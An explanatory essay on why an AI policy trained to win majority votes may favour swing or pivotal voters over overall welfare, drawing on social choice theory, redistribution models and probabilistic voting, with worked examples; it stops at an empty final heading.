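# When training for majority approval favours pivotal voters over overall welfare

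## Majority approval, welfare and the argument that they come apart

Majority approval and welfare are two standards for judging a decision that affects a group of people. A policy has majority approval over a rival if more than half of the voters prefer it. Its welfare is the sum of everyone's utility, where a person's utility measures how good the outcome is for them. Philosophers and legal scholars have compared the two standards since the early nineteenth century. The comparison now also matters in AI research, because some researchers train systems to design rules for sharing money and reward the systems for winning votes. Such a system may learn to direct benefits to the people whose votes decide the outcome, even when a different rule would produce more welfare.

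Five people share a common fund. Under policy A, the fund pays for something they all use, worth 3 to each of them, for a total of 15. Under policy B, the fund is split into individual payments, with three people getting 4 each and two getting nothing, for a total of 12. If each person votes for the policy that gives them more, B wins by 3 votes to 2. Compared with A, the three winners gain 1 each and the two losers lose 3 each, so the group is worse off by 3 overall.

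These figures treat a unit of payment as a unit of utility for everyone, but the conclusion that A is better does not depend on that. If extra money matters less the more a person has, B looks even worse. With utility equal to the square root of the payment, for example, A scores about 8.7 and B scores 6. A is also better for the worst-off person, who gets 3 under A and 0 under B. Policies worse than B could also beat A. One that pays 3.01 to three people and nothing to the other two would win by the same margin, with a total of 9.03.

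The economist Charles Manski (2024) formalises the difference in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*. Majority voting picks B when more than half the population gets more utility from B (P[u(B) > u(A)] > ½). Maximising welfare picks B when average utility is higher under B (E[u(B)] > E[u(A)]). Majority voting aggregates ordinal preferences (which option each person ranks higher), while welfare aggregates cardinal ones (by how much). The two rules agree when the median of people's individual gains has the same sign as the mean, a condition Manski takes from the social choice theorist Marcus Pivato. In the example, the gains from moving to B are +1, +1, +1, −3 and −3, so the median is +1, the mean is −0.6, and the rules disagree.

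Pivato called agreement between majority approval and welfare "a mild assumption". Manski is more cautious, and the example shows why. Suppose everyone's utility must be between 0 and 5. Someone who knows that A gives everyone 3 and that B won by 3 votes to 2 can conclude only that B's total is between 9 and 21. A's total of 15 is the midpoint of that range, so in this case the vote doesn't help determine which policy is better.

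Real elections can reflect how much people care. The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely argued in 1977 that people with little at stake are less likely to vote or to try to persuade others. If two of B's three winners stayed at home, A would win by 2 votes to 1. In the chapter *Simple Majority Voting* of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described how a minority that feels strongly can trade votes to win over a few marginal members of the majority. The two losers could each offer 1 to one of the winners in return for a vote for A. That person would end up with 5 instead of 4, and the losers with 2 each instead of nothing. Neither correction operates when a system's reward comes from a single ballot in which everybody votes and nobody bargains.

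### Why anyone would train on votes

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by trial and reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard description, in which an agent interacts with an environment. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its situation to an action, which in most of the cases relevant here is a division of benefits. A reward function scores the agent's actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of those scores. If the score is the number of votes won against A, and the fund holds 12 in cash, then B (or something close to it) is the best the system can do. A fourth vote would require paying four people more than 3 each, which would exceed the 12 available.

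Training needs far more votes than live participants could cast, so researchers use simulated voters, which are models that predict how people would act and vote. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained neural networks to imitate recorded human play in an investment game, then trained a redistribution policy to win those networks' votes.

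The obvious alternative is to train on an explicit measure of welfare. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tax-setting system, the AI Economist, whose designers rewarded it for the product of productivity and equality. The designers had to choose that measure, and others could reasonably have wanted more weight on the poorest. Koster and colleagues give this as their reason for turning to votes, since researchers may be biased or unrepresentative. With a vote, researchers don't have to choose the objective, and the people who live under the rule have the say.

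The relief is only partial because, as Tacchetti and colleagues point out, researchers still choose whom to sample and how to combine the answers, and simple majority rule may disenfranchise people with legitimate minority views. Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the word "democratic". They argue that democracy also involves leadership, organised groups and deliberation, and that people may change their preferences while they deliberate. A procedure that tallies existing preferences arguably cannot allow for such changes. Unlike the argument below, which is about votes failing to track welfare, their objection is about legitimacy and would stand even if votes tracked welfare perfectly.

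### The argument in five premises

1. Votes are the system's only source of reward.
2. A unit of benefit wins more votes from some people than from others.
3. The policy can tell these people apart and steer benefits to them.
4. Training finds the allocation that wins the most votes.
5. That allocation has lower welfare than an available alternative.

If all five premises hold, training produces a system that passes over a better allocation in order to give more to the people whose votes are easiest to win. Premises 1, 4 and 5 alone show that the system does worse than it could. Premises 2 and 3 explain why, since without them the loss might come from something else, such as voters misjudging their own interests.

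Designers choose whether votes are the only source of reward, so they can make the premise false. They can add a term to the reward that protects minorities, as Koster and colleagues suggest, or guarantee everybody a minimum. Developers commonly train large language models on people's choices between pairs of responses, which resemble votes, but they also use other signals. Training on these choices need not serve users well on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the shortfall as "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility under the learned policy.

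In the five-person example, people respond unequally to benefits even though they are identical. Against a rival worth 3, a benefit of 2 wins no vote, a benefit just above 3 wins one, and anything beyond that wins nothing more. One extra unit therefore wins the vote of a person already promised 2.5 but not of a person promised nothing. In other settings the people themselves differ, since some have settled loyalties and others would change sides for very little. The premise would be false if each unit of utility raised every person's chance of voting for the policy by the same amount, however much that person already had. Expected votes would then rise and fall with welfare, and a reward per vote would favour A. The premise would also be false if people voted for the larger total and ignored their own share.

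Steering requires a targetable benefit, meaning one that the policy can give to some people and withhold from others. Cash is targetable, unlike most of the benefit of clean air within a single town. Steering also requires information that distinguishes people. A deterministic policy whose inputs are identical for all five people must pay them all the same, which rules out B. Hiding people's identities does not necessarily remove this information. Koster and colleagues built their system to ignore which player sat in which seat, but its inputs included the players' endowments, so it could still treat rich and poor differently. Language models with user accounts have more information about each person. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) lists custom instructions, settings and persistent memory as context that lets one policy serve different users differently.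 The paper aims to extend welfare guarantees to particular groups of users, so the ability to tell people apart is not harmful in itself.

The fourth premise can fail in more than one way. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that these algorithms can settle on suboptimal policies without any diagnostic sign, so a system might miss the targeting that would have won it more votes. The simulated voters may also be wrong. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that researchers need good models of people to train a mechanism (the rules under which people interact and are paid), but need people's reactions to that mechanism to build good models. A policy might therefore win over the simulated voters with an allocation that real people would reject.

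"The most votes" is also undefined until a rival policy is specified. B beats A, but B loses by 3 votes to 2 to a policy that gives 5 to one of B's three winners, 1 to each of B's two losers and nothing to the other two people, even though that policy's total is only 7. The policy that training finds therefore depends on which rivals the system trained against.

The premise that welfare is lower is probably the easiest to take for granted, and it needs the most care. Moving money between people does not by itself reduce the total. If B had paid three people 5 each, its total would have matched A's, and any complaint against it would have been about distribution. In the example, welfare falls because cash replaces a shared good that is worth more. Welfare could also fall because the favoured people gain less from each unit than others would. If they gain more, for instance because the votes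 that cost least to win belong to poor people, for whom a unit of money does more, chasing votes can raise welfare. The system must also have been able to choose the better alternative.

People's reactions further complicate this last premise. Those who receive nothing may stop paying into the fund, which shrinks it for everybody. This makes neglect more harmful, but it also reduces the policy's reward for neglect, because the favoured majority's payments fall too. Training over many rounds of contributions could therefore push the policy towards keeping the minority contributing in order to win the majority's votes.

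### Exploiting a minority without targeting the few who decide

Any other three people could have replaced the three winners in the first example, who were not undecided or easy to persuade. The example shows a majority exploiting a minority, which can happen without targeting the few people whose votes decide the result.

Buchanan and Tullock describe a township of one hundred farmers who vote on each road repair and share the cost through a tax. Suppose that 51 of them vote only for repairs to their own group's roads, while the other 49 judge every repair by a common standard. The 49 never get a road repaired but still pay almost half the bill. Because the 51 consider only their own share of the cost, they keep their roads in better condition than the full cost would justify. The 49 can break this majority by offering two of its members very good roads, but the new majority can be broken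 just as easily.

The closest theoretical match to the five-person example is the model in Lizzeri and Persico (2001), *The Provision of Public Goods Under Alternative Electoral Incentives*. Every voter owns one unit of money and has no prior preference between the two candidates. A candidate can promise either a public good, which uses up all the money and gives each voter utility G, or a set of taxes and transfers that adds up to zero. Let G be 3/2, so the public good is worth 50% more than it costs. A rival can still beat it by taking everything from a little over a third of the voters and giving the rest slightly more than ½ each, which leaves them just above 3/2. At G = 7/4 the rival can outbid the public good for just under 4/7 of the voters, still a majority. The public good becomes unbeatable only when G passes 2, because no balanced budget can then offer more than half the voters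 something better. In this model, transfers can therefore defeat a policy worth almost twice as much in total. The voters are identical, so the failure arises only because transfers can be targeted at some voters and the public good can't. An older explanation in economics was that such failures came from differences between voters, in particular the gap between the median and the average.

Targeting only the deciding voters requires a different electorate, such as one where loyalties fix most of the votes. Suppose two of the five people will always vote for A, two will always vote for B, and the fifth will vote for whichever pays them more. B can now win by paying 4 to the fifth person and nothing to anyone else, including its own two supporters, while A pays 15 in total. A policy that leaves most people worse off than its rival can therefore win, which could not happen if everyone voted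 for the larger payment.

The two effects also require different evidence. A trained policy that pays most people well at the expense of a few may not have learned whose votes are easiest to win. To test whether it has, a researcher could change how firmly one group is attached to a side, keep the group's needs and size fixed, and check whether payments to that group change.

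## Median, swing, core and pivotal voters

The median voter is the one in the middle when voters are ordered by their preferred policy on one dimension, such as the size of the school budget. A swing voter is nearly indifferent between the options on the ballot, so a small benefit can change their vote. A core voter has a strong prior attachment to one side. A voter is pivotal if changing their vote would change who wins, given how everyone else votes. Swing voters are not necessarily pivotal, and both swing and pivotal voters can hold opinions far from the middle.

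In the electorate below, the median, swing, core and pivotal voters are all different people. Two candidates, X and Y, have promised the same school budget, so people choose between them on other grounds. The last column gives the benefit the rival candidate would have to offer to change each person's vote.

| Voter | Preferred school budget | Income | Votes for | Benefit needed to change vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
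| Ada | 10 | 120 | X | 9 |
| Ben | 20 | 70 | Y | 40 |
| Cleo | 30 | 33 | Y | 10 |
| Dan | 40 | 52 | X | 8 |
| Eve | 50 | 41 | Y | 12 |
| Finn | 60 | 27 | X | 9 |
| Gus | 70 | 22 | X | 11 |
| Hana | 80 | 18 | Y | 1 |
| Ian | 90 | 12 | X | 10 |

X wins by 5 votes to 4. Eve is the median voter, because four people want a smaller school budget than she does and four want a larger one. Hana is a swing voter and Ben is a core voter for Y. None of these three is pivotal, because X would still have won if any one of them had switched. The five people who voted for X are pivotal, because Y would have won if any one of them had switched. Cleo has the median income but is not a median, swing, core or pivotal voter.

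Hana's vote takes the fewest units to win over, but it can't change this result. X already wins 5 to 4, and giving Hana 1 unit would only make it 6 to 3. Y already has her vote, and to win it would need somebody like Dan, who takes 8 units to win over. A system rewarded for each vote would therefore gain by giving Hana the unit on X's behalf, while a system rewarded only for winning would not.

Being pivotal isn't enough to attract benefits either. In the earlier electorate, two people always vote for A, two always vote for B, and B wins by paying the fifth. B's two loyal supporters are just as pivotal as the fifth person, since B would lose without either of them. But B has no reason to pay them, because they will vote for B anyway. Targeting a person is worthwhile when their vote can be changed and is likely to affect the result.

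In *What Exactly Is a Swing Voter?*, Mayer (2007) measured how movable voters were, using American surveys in which people rated each presidential candidate from 0 to 100 before the election and reported their vote afterwards. Among those who rated the candidates more than 50 points apart, 99% voted for the one they rated higher. Mayer counted people as swing voters if their two ratings were within 15 points of each other. They made up an average of 23% of voters between 1972 and 2004, ranging from 34% in 1976 to 13% in 2004. Calling oneself an independent was a poor guide to being a swing voter, since only 40% of independents who leaned towards neither party met this definition.

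Mayer also compares this definition with Stanley Kelley's older one, which covers the "marginal" voters who gave the winner the last votes needed for a majority. The two definitions cover the same people in a close election, but in a landslide Kelley's group probably includes some who are not swing voters, because the loser would have to win over people who clearly prefer the winner.

### The median voter theorem

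The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median voter's favourite policy beats every alternative under certain conditions. The options must lie along a line, for example from a low tax rate to a high one. Each voter must have a single favourite and like options less the further they lie from it on either side, which is called having single-peaked preferences. Preferences need not be symmetric, so a voter may dislike a tax rate that is too high more than one that is too low. Everyone must also vote, choosing whichever of two options they prefer.

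*Models in Political Economy* (Osborne, 2025) gives the full proof. Let the number of voters, n, be odd, and let m be the median voter's favourite option. The median voter and everyone whose favourite is below m prefer m to any higher option, because the higher option is further from their favourite in the same direction. They number at least (n + 1)/2, which is a majority. The same reasoning applies to any lower option, with the median voter joining everyone whose favourite is above m. So m is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one-on-one.

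Anthony Downs applied the idea to competition between parties in 1957. Suppose two candidates care only about winning, know what voters want and can promise any policy on the line. If one promises anything other than m, the other can win by promising m, so both end up at m. A system that sets a single number and is rewarded for winning can also safely choose m, because no other number beats it.

The median voter's favourite can be a poor choice for the group. Suppose five households vote on the height of a flood wall. Three live on a hill and want 1, 2 and 3 feet, and two live by the river and want 8 and 9 feet. Each hill household loses 1 unit of utility for every foot the wall differs from its preferred height, and each river household loses 4. The median choice is 3 feet, which beats 8 feet by 3 votes to 2. But at 3 feet the households lose 47 units in total, 44 of which fall on the river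 households. At 8 feet the total loss is only 22 units.

The result changes if all five households care equally. If everyone loses 1 per foot, the winning height of 3 feet is also the best, with a total loss of 14. The median always minimises the sum of distances, because moving away from it takes the policy further from more than half the people. But if each household's loss is the square of its distance, the best height is the average of the five favourites, 4.6 feet, where the total loss is 53.2, compared with 66 at the median. So the median may not be the best height even when no minority cares more, because some people are far from the middle and large differences hurt disproportionately. Nobody has directed benefits at the median household in either case.

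### Redistribution chosen by the median earner

Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, used the median voter to explain how much governments redistribute. In their model, people differ in how productive they are and choose how much to work. The government takes the same fraction t of everyone's earnings and pays the money back in equal shares. If average income is ȳ, each person receives tȳ, so someone who earns y gains t(ȳ − y) on net. People below the average gain and people above it lose.

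In most countries a few very high incomes pull the average above the median, so more than half the population would gain. If incomes were fixed, a median earner below the average would want to tax everything and share it equally. Meltzer and Richard observe that this version of the theory "explains too much". In their model the limit comes from work incentives, because people work less when they keep less of what they earn. The voter who decides, with income y_d, wants to raise the tax until

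ȳ + t(dȳ/dt) = y_d.

The right-hand side is the extra tax this voter pays when the rate rises slightly. The left-hand side is the extra payment each person receives, after allowing for the fall in average income. A voter who earns the average or more prefers no tax.

The median earner decides because people with higher incomes always prefer lower tax rates. For any two rates, supporters of the lower one therefore have higher incomes than supporters of the higher one. Osborne shows that this kind of ordering, known as single-crossing preferences, is enough to make the middle person's favourite win, even when preferences are not single-peaked. The ordering here is by income, so the median voter is also the median earner, unlike Eve and Cleo, who are different people.

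The tax rate depends on m, now the ratio of average income to the median earner's income. In a simple case of the model, the payments themselves don't affect how much people work, and earnings fall in proportion to the share that people keep. The median earner's preferred rate is then

t = (m − 1)/(2m − 1).

The rate is about 17% if average income is 1.25 times the median, 25% if it is 1.5 times, and 33% if it is twice the median.

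If a unit of money is worth the same to everyone, this redistribution lowers welfare, because people work less. In the simple case, the total value of consumption, less the cost of effort, falls by the fraction t², where t is the tax rate, or about 6% at a rate of 25%. If a unit is worth more to poorer people, some redistribution raises welfare, and the tax rate the median earner chooses could be too high or too low. Because the payments are equal, the largest net gains go to those who earn least, not to the median earner.

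The model has had limited success in empirical tests. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* used data on American states from 1979 to 1991 and found little evidence that inequality increases redistribution. *Inequality and the size of US state government* (2021) also rejects the prediction using state data, and finds that inequality from capital income is associated with smaller state governments.

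### Director's law

Director's law, named after the Chicago economist Aaron Director, is a different claim about who gains. In *Director's Law of Public Income Redistribution*, Stigler (1970) argued that any group able to control the state will use it to improve its own position, and that in modern democracies this group tends to be the middle classes, who gain at the expense of both the rich and the poor.

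The difference from Meltzer and Richard comes from what the government can do with the money. If five people earn 10, 30, 40, 50 and 170, a 20% tax raises 60. The government can pay everyone 12, or fund a service that only the middle three use, worth 20 to each. This example ignores any effect of the tax or spending on how much people work.

| Income | Net gain from equal payments | Net gain from the middle-class service |
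|---|---|---|
| 10 | +10 | −2 |
| 30 | +6 | +14 |
| 40 | +4 | +12 |
| 50 | +2 | +10 |
| 170 | −22 | −34 |

The service beats equal payments by 3 votes to 2, even though the poorest person now pays in and gets nothing back. Equal payments suit the median earner only until someone proposes a benefit that excludes the poorest.

The middle three can't count on keeping this advantage. A rival could spend the same 60 by giving 10 to the poorest person, 25 to the person who earns 50 and 25 to the richest. All three would be better off than under the service, so the rival would win by 3 votes to 2. *Still a Director's Law?*, a survey of research on redistribution, points out more generally that the median voter argument for the law needs strong assumptions, and that other patterns are equally plausible without them.

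The evidence supports the idea that the middle does well more strongly than the idea that the poor lose. In *The Effect of Inequality on Redistribution*, Boskin, Elnahal and Zhang (2024) divided each American state's population into five income groups and estimated how taxes and transfers respond when one group's share of market income changes. The response offset a larger part of the change for the middle group than for any other, which they consider consistent with Director's law. But this finding concerns protection against changes in income, which a group can have without gaining overall.

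Elkjaer and Iversen (2022) found that across 17 advanced democracies between 1980 and 2019, redistribution compensated the middle class for rising inequality and, to a surprising degree, the poor as well. The United States was a large outlier. Stigler's claim was mainly about public services such as education, so evidence about cash transfers can't settle it. But Scervini reports in *Political economy of Director's law* that several studies have found that spending on services reduces inequality.

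### Dividing a fixed sum

The median voter theorem fails for targetable benefits because the options can no longer be placed along a line so that everyone's preferences are single-peaked. Suppose three people must divide 12 units by majority vote, and each cares only about their own share. Consider the divisions (6, 6, 0), (7, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 11). The third person likes the first division least, the second person the second, and the first person the third. With single-peaked preferences, nobody could like the middle division least, but each of these divisions is somebody's last choice, so any of them placed in the middle would break the condition.

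Every division also loses to some other division. At least one person receives something, and another division can split that person's share between the other two. Both of them gain, so the new division wins by 2 votes to 1. This is true even of an equal split. The following sequence starts from an equal split and returns to it, with a majority in favour of each change.

| Division | Who prefers it to the previous one |
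|---|---|
| (4, 4, 4) | starting point |
| (6, 6, 0) | first and second person |
| (7, 0, 5) | first and third person |
| (0, 1, 11) | second and third person |
| (4, 4, 4) | first and second person |

The total is 12 at every step, so the cycle doesn't change welfare if each unit is worth the same to everyone. If utility is the square root of the payment, welfare is 6 at the equal split and about 4.3 at (0, 1, 11). A majority supports every change that lowers welfare, as well as the change that raises it again.

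William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that when people compete for a fixed prize and know how others will vote, they form coalitions only just large enough to win. Any additional member would take a share without being needed for the win. If five people divide 12 units, a coalition of three can take 4 each, while four would get 3 each and five would get 2.4. Three members of a larger coalition can therefore gain by dropping the others. Under Policy B, which paid 4 to three people and nothing to two, the three who were paid form a minimum winning coalition in this sense. Riker's argument predicts how many people will win but not which ones, and five people can form ten different groups of three.

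Larger coalitions make sense when votes are uncertain, because extra members provide a margin of safety. They also make sense when every vote earns a reward. For example, a proposal that gives one person nothing and the other four 3 each beats an equal split of 2.4 each by 4 votes to 1. Laslier and Picard (2000), in *Distributive politics*, point out that such proposals can form cycles, in which all but one person supports each change. Rewarding every vote may therefore leave out fewer people than rewarding only a win, though the person left out can change from one proposal to the next.

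### How far majority voting can wander

Majority votes can cycle over policies that differ in several dimensions, as well as over divisions of money. McKelvey (1979) showed in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that, under fairly weak conditions, a chain of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to almost any other. The main requirements are that small changes in policy produce small changes in utility and that no two people have the same preferences over nearby policies. Someone who controls the order of proposals can therefore steer the votes to almost any policy.

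McKelvey found that a series of majority votes can lead to policies that everyone likes less than some available alternative. This can happen in the dividing game if the group can also throw money away. From (0, 1, 11), a proposal to discard 8 units and pay out (2, 2, 0) wins the votes of the first and second person. Four majority votes have then taken the group from (4, 4, 4) to a division that is worse for all three, even though each voter chose correctly between the two options every time. The total paid out has fallen from 12 to 4.

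Some problems with more than one dimension do have a stable answer. Osborne shows that if a policy consists of two numbers and voters judge it by adding up its distance from their favourite on each, the pair of medians beats or ties with every alternative. This result doesn't extend to three or more numbers. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which the average voter's favourite policy can't lose if a challenger needs 64% of the vote to win.

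Another objection is that voters may rarely take the paths that McKelvey's theorem allows. Feld, Grofman and Miller show in *Limits on Agenda Control* that when policies are points in a space, moving a group towards the centre is much easier than moving it away, so realistic sequences of proposals will probably end near the centre. This result is less reassuring when voters are dividing money. One way to narrow down the likely outcomes is to discard any proposal if another beats it and does at least as well against every possible rival. Laslier and Picard found that this method eliminates no proposals in the money-dividing game when parties seek as many votes as possible.

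### Training against the last opponent

Suppose a system learns to divide the 12 units by repeatedly looking for a policy that beats its previous one. It could follow the cycle in the table, winning every round by 2 votes to 1, and return to the equal split after four rounds with no overall improvement. Laslier and Picard connect this kind of process, in which each party answers the other's last proposal with one that defeats it, to the set of policies that majority cycles can reach. In the dividing game, that set includes divisions with almost any degree of inequality.

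The final policy would then depend on when training stopped. At (6, 6, 0), the system might appear to have learned that the third person's vote wasn't worth winning, although all three people are identical and the next round would have favoured the third person again. A researcher could check for this by repeating the training from different random starting points and stopping it at different times. If different people are neglected in different runs, the system hasn't learned that certain people's votes are easier to win.

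Cycling is less of a problem if the system must do well against a range of opponents. Laslier and Picard show that a party can protect itself by randomising its proposal so that each person's share is equally likely to be anything from zero to twice the average. With three people and 12 units, each share would range from 0 to 8. A rival who offers someone y units wins that person's vote with probability y/8, up to a maximum of 1. Each unit adds at most one-eighth of a vote on average, whoever receives it, so a rival with 12 units can expect to win at most 1.5 of the three votes, or half.

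The argument's second premise fails against such an opponent, because a benefit of up to 8 units wins as many votes from one person as from another. Individual proposals can still be quite unequal, but nobody receives more than twice the average share. This result assumes that parties want as many votes as possible. Laslier found in *Party objectives in the "Divide a dollar" electoral competition* that, in a version with three groups of unequal size, parties concerned only with winning favour the members of small groups.

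A system might approach this behaviour by training against all its past opponents instead of only the latest. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in two-player games with finitely many strategies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, average play approaches an equilibrium if each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the other's whole history. The individual policies may still keep changing, so a developer who deploys only the last one may not get play close to the equilibrium.

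Trained systems don't necessarily cycle. A fixed rival doesn't change its offer in response to the system's, and a system that can't tell people apart can't shift benefits between them. The cycles above also depend on people switching their vote as soon as one offer is slightly better than another. If a slightly better offer makes them only slightly more likely to switch, a stable division can exist. In Osborne's simple examples, that division gives more to swing voters and to people whose votes are more likely to be pivotal.

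## How competition for votes sets the weight of each group

Lindbeck and Weibull (1987), in *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition*, worked out which division of a budget among voters is stable when a slightly better offer makes people only slightly more likely to switch parties. In their model, two parties promise payments to groups of voters out of the same fixed budget. Part of each voter's utility comes from money, and the parties can predict this part. The rest, called loyalty here, comes from everything else about the parties, such as their ideology or candidates' personalities. The parties can't observe any one person's loyalty, but they can learn from opinion polls how loyalties vary within each group.

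Suppose party A offers a voter x, party B offers y, and v(x) is the utility of receiving x. The voter chooses A if the utility gained from A's better offer, v(x) − v(y), is greater than their loyalty to B. This loyalty is negative for people who lean towards A. The chance that a member of the group votes for A is therefore

P = F(v(x) − v(y)),

where F(t) is the fraction of the group whose loyalty to B is less than t.

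### Where the parties stop moving money

One more unit of money raises a voter's utility by the marginal utility, v′(x). This wins their vote only if they were just short of choosing the party already. The share of such voters in a group depends on the density f, the fraction of the group per unit of loyalty at the point of indifference. A small payment therefore adds v′(x) × f expected votes per unit spent.

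If this product is higher in one group than in another, a party can gain votes by moving money from the second group to the first. As it does so, marginal utility falls in the group that gains money and rises in the group that loses it. Once the product is the same in every group, the party can't gain more votes by moving money.

The two parties also make identical offers. They face the same densities, because the people who are nearly indifferent between A and B are the same for both. Dividing A's condition by B's cancels these densities, so the ratio v′(x)/v′(y) must be the same in every group. If A offered one group more than B did, it would have to offer some other group less than B did to stay within its budget. The ratio would then be below 1 in the first group and above 1 in the second, so it would not be the same in every group.

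When the offers are identical, v(x) − v(y) is zero, so the people on the point of switching are those with no loyalty to either side. The payment to each member of group g, written x_g, then satisfies

v′(x_g) × f_g(0) = λ,

where f_g(0) is the group's density at zero loyalty and λ is the same number for every group. Someone who wanted to maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utility, using f_g(0) as the weights, would choose exactly these payments. Competition for votes therefore gives each person a weight, which is larger in groups with more people close to indifference. Banks and Duggan (2005), in *Probabilistic Voting in the Spatial Model of Elections*, prove general results of this kind, in which stable outcomes maximise a weighted sum of utilities.

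### Why a stable division can now exist

In the earlier game, where three people divide 12 units, no outcome was stable because a tiny change in an offer could switch a whole vote. When loyalties are uncertain, such a change only slightly shifts the chance of winning that vote. Suppose utility is the logarithm of the payment and loyalties follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero. A voter then chooses an offer of x over an offer of y with probability x/(x + y). Without uncertainty, the division (6, 6, 0) beat an equal split of 4 each by 2 votes to 1. It now gets an expected 0.6 of a vote from each of the first two people and none from the third, or 1.2 votes out of 3. Even a small change from the equal split, to (4.1, 4.1, 3.8), gets slightly less than half the votes on average, because the third person's chance of voting for it falls by more than the other two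 people's chances rise combined.

The equal split is stable only if the uncertainty is large enough. If loyalties were only a quarter as spread out, the chance would become x⁴/(x⁴ + y⁴), and (6, 6, 0) would win about 1.67 votes on average against the equal split. The equal split would then be unstable, and no other division could be stable because none satisfies the condition above. Lindbeck and Weibull give a sufficient condition for stability, which compares the density's rate of change with the rate at which marginal utility falls. Logarithmic utility and logistic loyalties just meet it. Duggan (2004), in *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium*, reports that when votes are almost perfectly predictable, this kind of model has an equilibrium only if the parties randomise their offers.

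In training, the amount of uncertainty depends partly on how researchers count simulated votes. If they add up each voter's predicted probability of voting for the policy, the reward changes smoothly as payments change. If they count only each voter's more likely choice, the reward jumps whenever that choice changes, and the cycles of the dividing game can return.

### Two groups and a budget of 24

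In this example, two groups are the same size, and there are 24 units to divide between each pair of people, one from each group. Utility is again the logarithm of the payment. Loyalties range evenly from −2 to 2 in the swing group, a density of 0.25, and from −10 to 10 in the loyal group, a density of 0.05. Neither group favours one party overall, but everyone in the swing group would change sides for 2 units of utility or less, compared with only a fifth of the loyal group.

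At an equal split of 12 each, one more unit raises a swing voter's chance of supporting the party by about 2.1 percentage points and a loyal voter's by about 0.4. Moving money to the swing group keeps winning votes until swing voters get 20 each and loyal voters get 4. At that point, one more unit has the same effect in either group, since 0.25/20 and 0.05/4 both equal 0.0125. A party offering this split can expect about 54% of the vote against a rival that offers 12 to everyone. Because the densities are constant in this example, the same split is also the best reply to any other reasonably similar offer, so a system trained against a fixed rival would learn it too.

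Welfare is lower than at the equal split because an extra unit is worth less to people who have 20 than to people who have 4. Dividing 17.9 units equally would produce the same welfare as the 20–4 split of 24. Targeting therefore lowers welfare as much as throwing away 6.1 units, about a quarter of the budget, and dividing the rest equally.

The cost depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. The table keeps the same densities and changes only the utility function.

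| Utility of a payment x | Swing voter gets | Loyal voter gets | Welfare loss, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/x | 16.6 | 7.4 | 15% |
| logarithm of x | 20 | 4 | 25% |
| square root of x | 23.1 | 0.9 | 31% |
| proportional to x | 24 | 0 | none |

In the last row, a unit of money always adds the same utility, so the swing group receives all the money. This assumes that the payments are small enough, relative to people's loyalties, for the densities to stay constant. Yet this outcome, the most unequal one, loses no welfare, because each unit is worth as much to a swing voter as to a loyal one. The gap between two groups' payments is therefore a poor guide to how much welfare a policy has lost.

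A group can also have a low density because most of its members favour the same party. With logistic loyalties, the density is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction who would vote for A if both parties made the same offer. The density is 0.25 for an evenly divided group but only about 0.05 for a group that splits 95 to 5, whichever party it prefers, so both parties neglect the second group.

Lindbeck and Weibull use this to derive an extreme form of Director's law. Suppose the poor, middle and rich groups are equally large and earn 10, 40 and 100 per person. 90% of the poor vote for party A, 90% of the rich vote for party B, and the middle group divides evenly. If utility is logarithmic and taxes don't affect earnings, both parties will propose final incomes of about 87 for the middle group and 31 for both the poor and the rich.

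### When vote-seeking maximises welfare

If every group has the same density at zero loyalty, every person gets the same weight, and a party that cares only about votes will choose the policy that maximises the sum of utilities. This is a serious objection to the argument's fifth premise, that the vote-winning allocation has lower welfare than an available alternative. In Lindbeck and Weibull's model, selfish voters and parties that want only power produce the same distribution of income as an all-powerful government devoted to welfare.

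The result holds because, when votes are uncertain, a household's chance of voting for a candidate depends on how much it would gain or lose. In the flood wall example, a 3-foot wall beat an 8-foot wall by 3 votes to 2, although the 8-foot wall was much better for the group. Now suppose two candidates propose these walls, and each household's loyalty is equally likely to fall anywhere from −25 to 25, so that each unit of utility changes its chance of voting for a candidate by 2 percentage points. The three hill households would each lose 5 units from the taller wall, so each has a 40% chance of voting for it. The two river households would each gain 20 units, so each has a 90% chance. The taller wall now gets 3 of the 5 votes on average. Duggan notes that when losses grow with the square of the distance, vote-seeking candidates will choose the average of everyone's favourites if an equilibrium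 exists. For the five households, this average is 4.6 feet, the height that maximises welfare.

What parties maximise when they seek votes depends on how votes respond to utility. In the result above, votes depend on the difference between the utilities that two policies offer. *Electoral outcomes with probabilistic voting and Nash social welfare maxima* (Coughlin and Nitzan, 1981) studies a model in which votes depend on the ratio, so that a voter chooses A with probability u(A)/(u(A) + u(B)). The parties then maximise the product of everyone's utilities, which favours more equal outcomes. For two people, utilities of 9 and 2 have a higher sum than 5 and 5, but a lower product. Duggan shows that the two models are equivalent, because maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms.

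This equivalence creates a difficulty for the objection. The utilities in these models are whatever numbers best describe how people vote, and Duggan warns that comparing them between people has no special moral basis. In the example with a budget of 24, the loyal group's votes respond one-fifth as strongly to money as the other group's. This could be because money matters just as much to the loyal group but their loyalties are five times as spread out, or because their loyalties are no more spread out but money matters to them only a fifth as much. Both explanations predict the same votes, but under the second, the 20–4 split maximises welfare.

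Votes alone therefore can't show that the 20–4 split is wasteful. That claim needs other evidence that the two groups benefit equally from money, such as data on their incomes or health. Votes alone can't show that a vote-trained policy maximises welfare either. That conclusion requires assuming that people whose votes respond weakly also have less at stake, but they may instead have strong political convictions, distrust the promise or never have heard about it.

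### Who votes and who knows what is on offer

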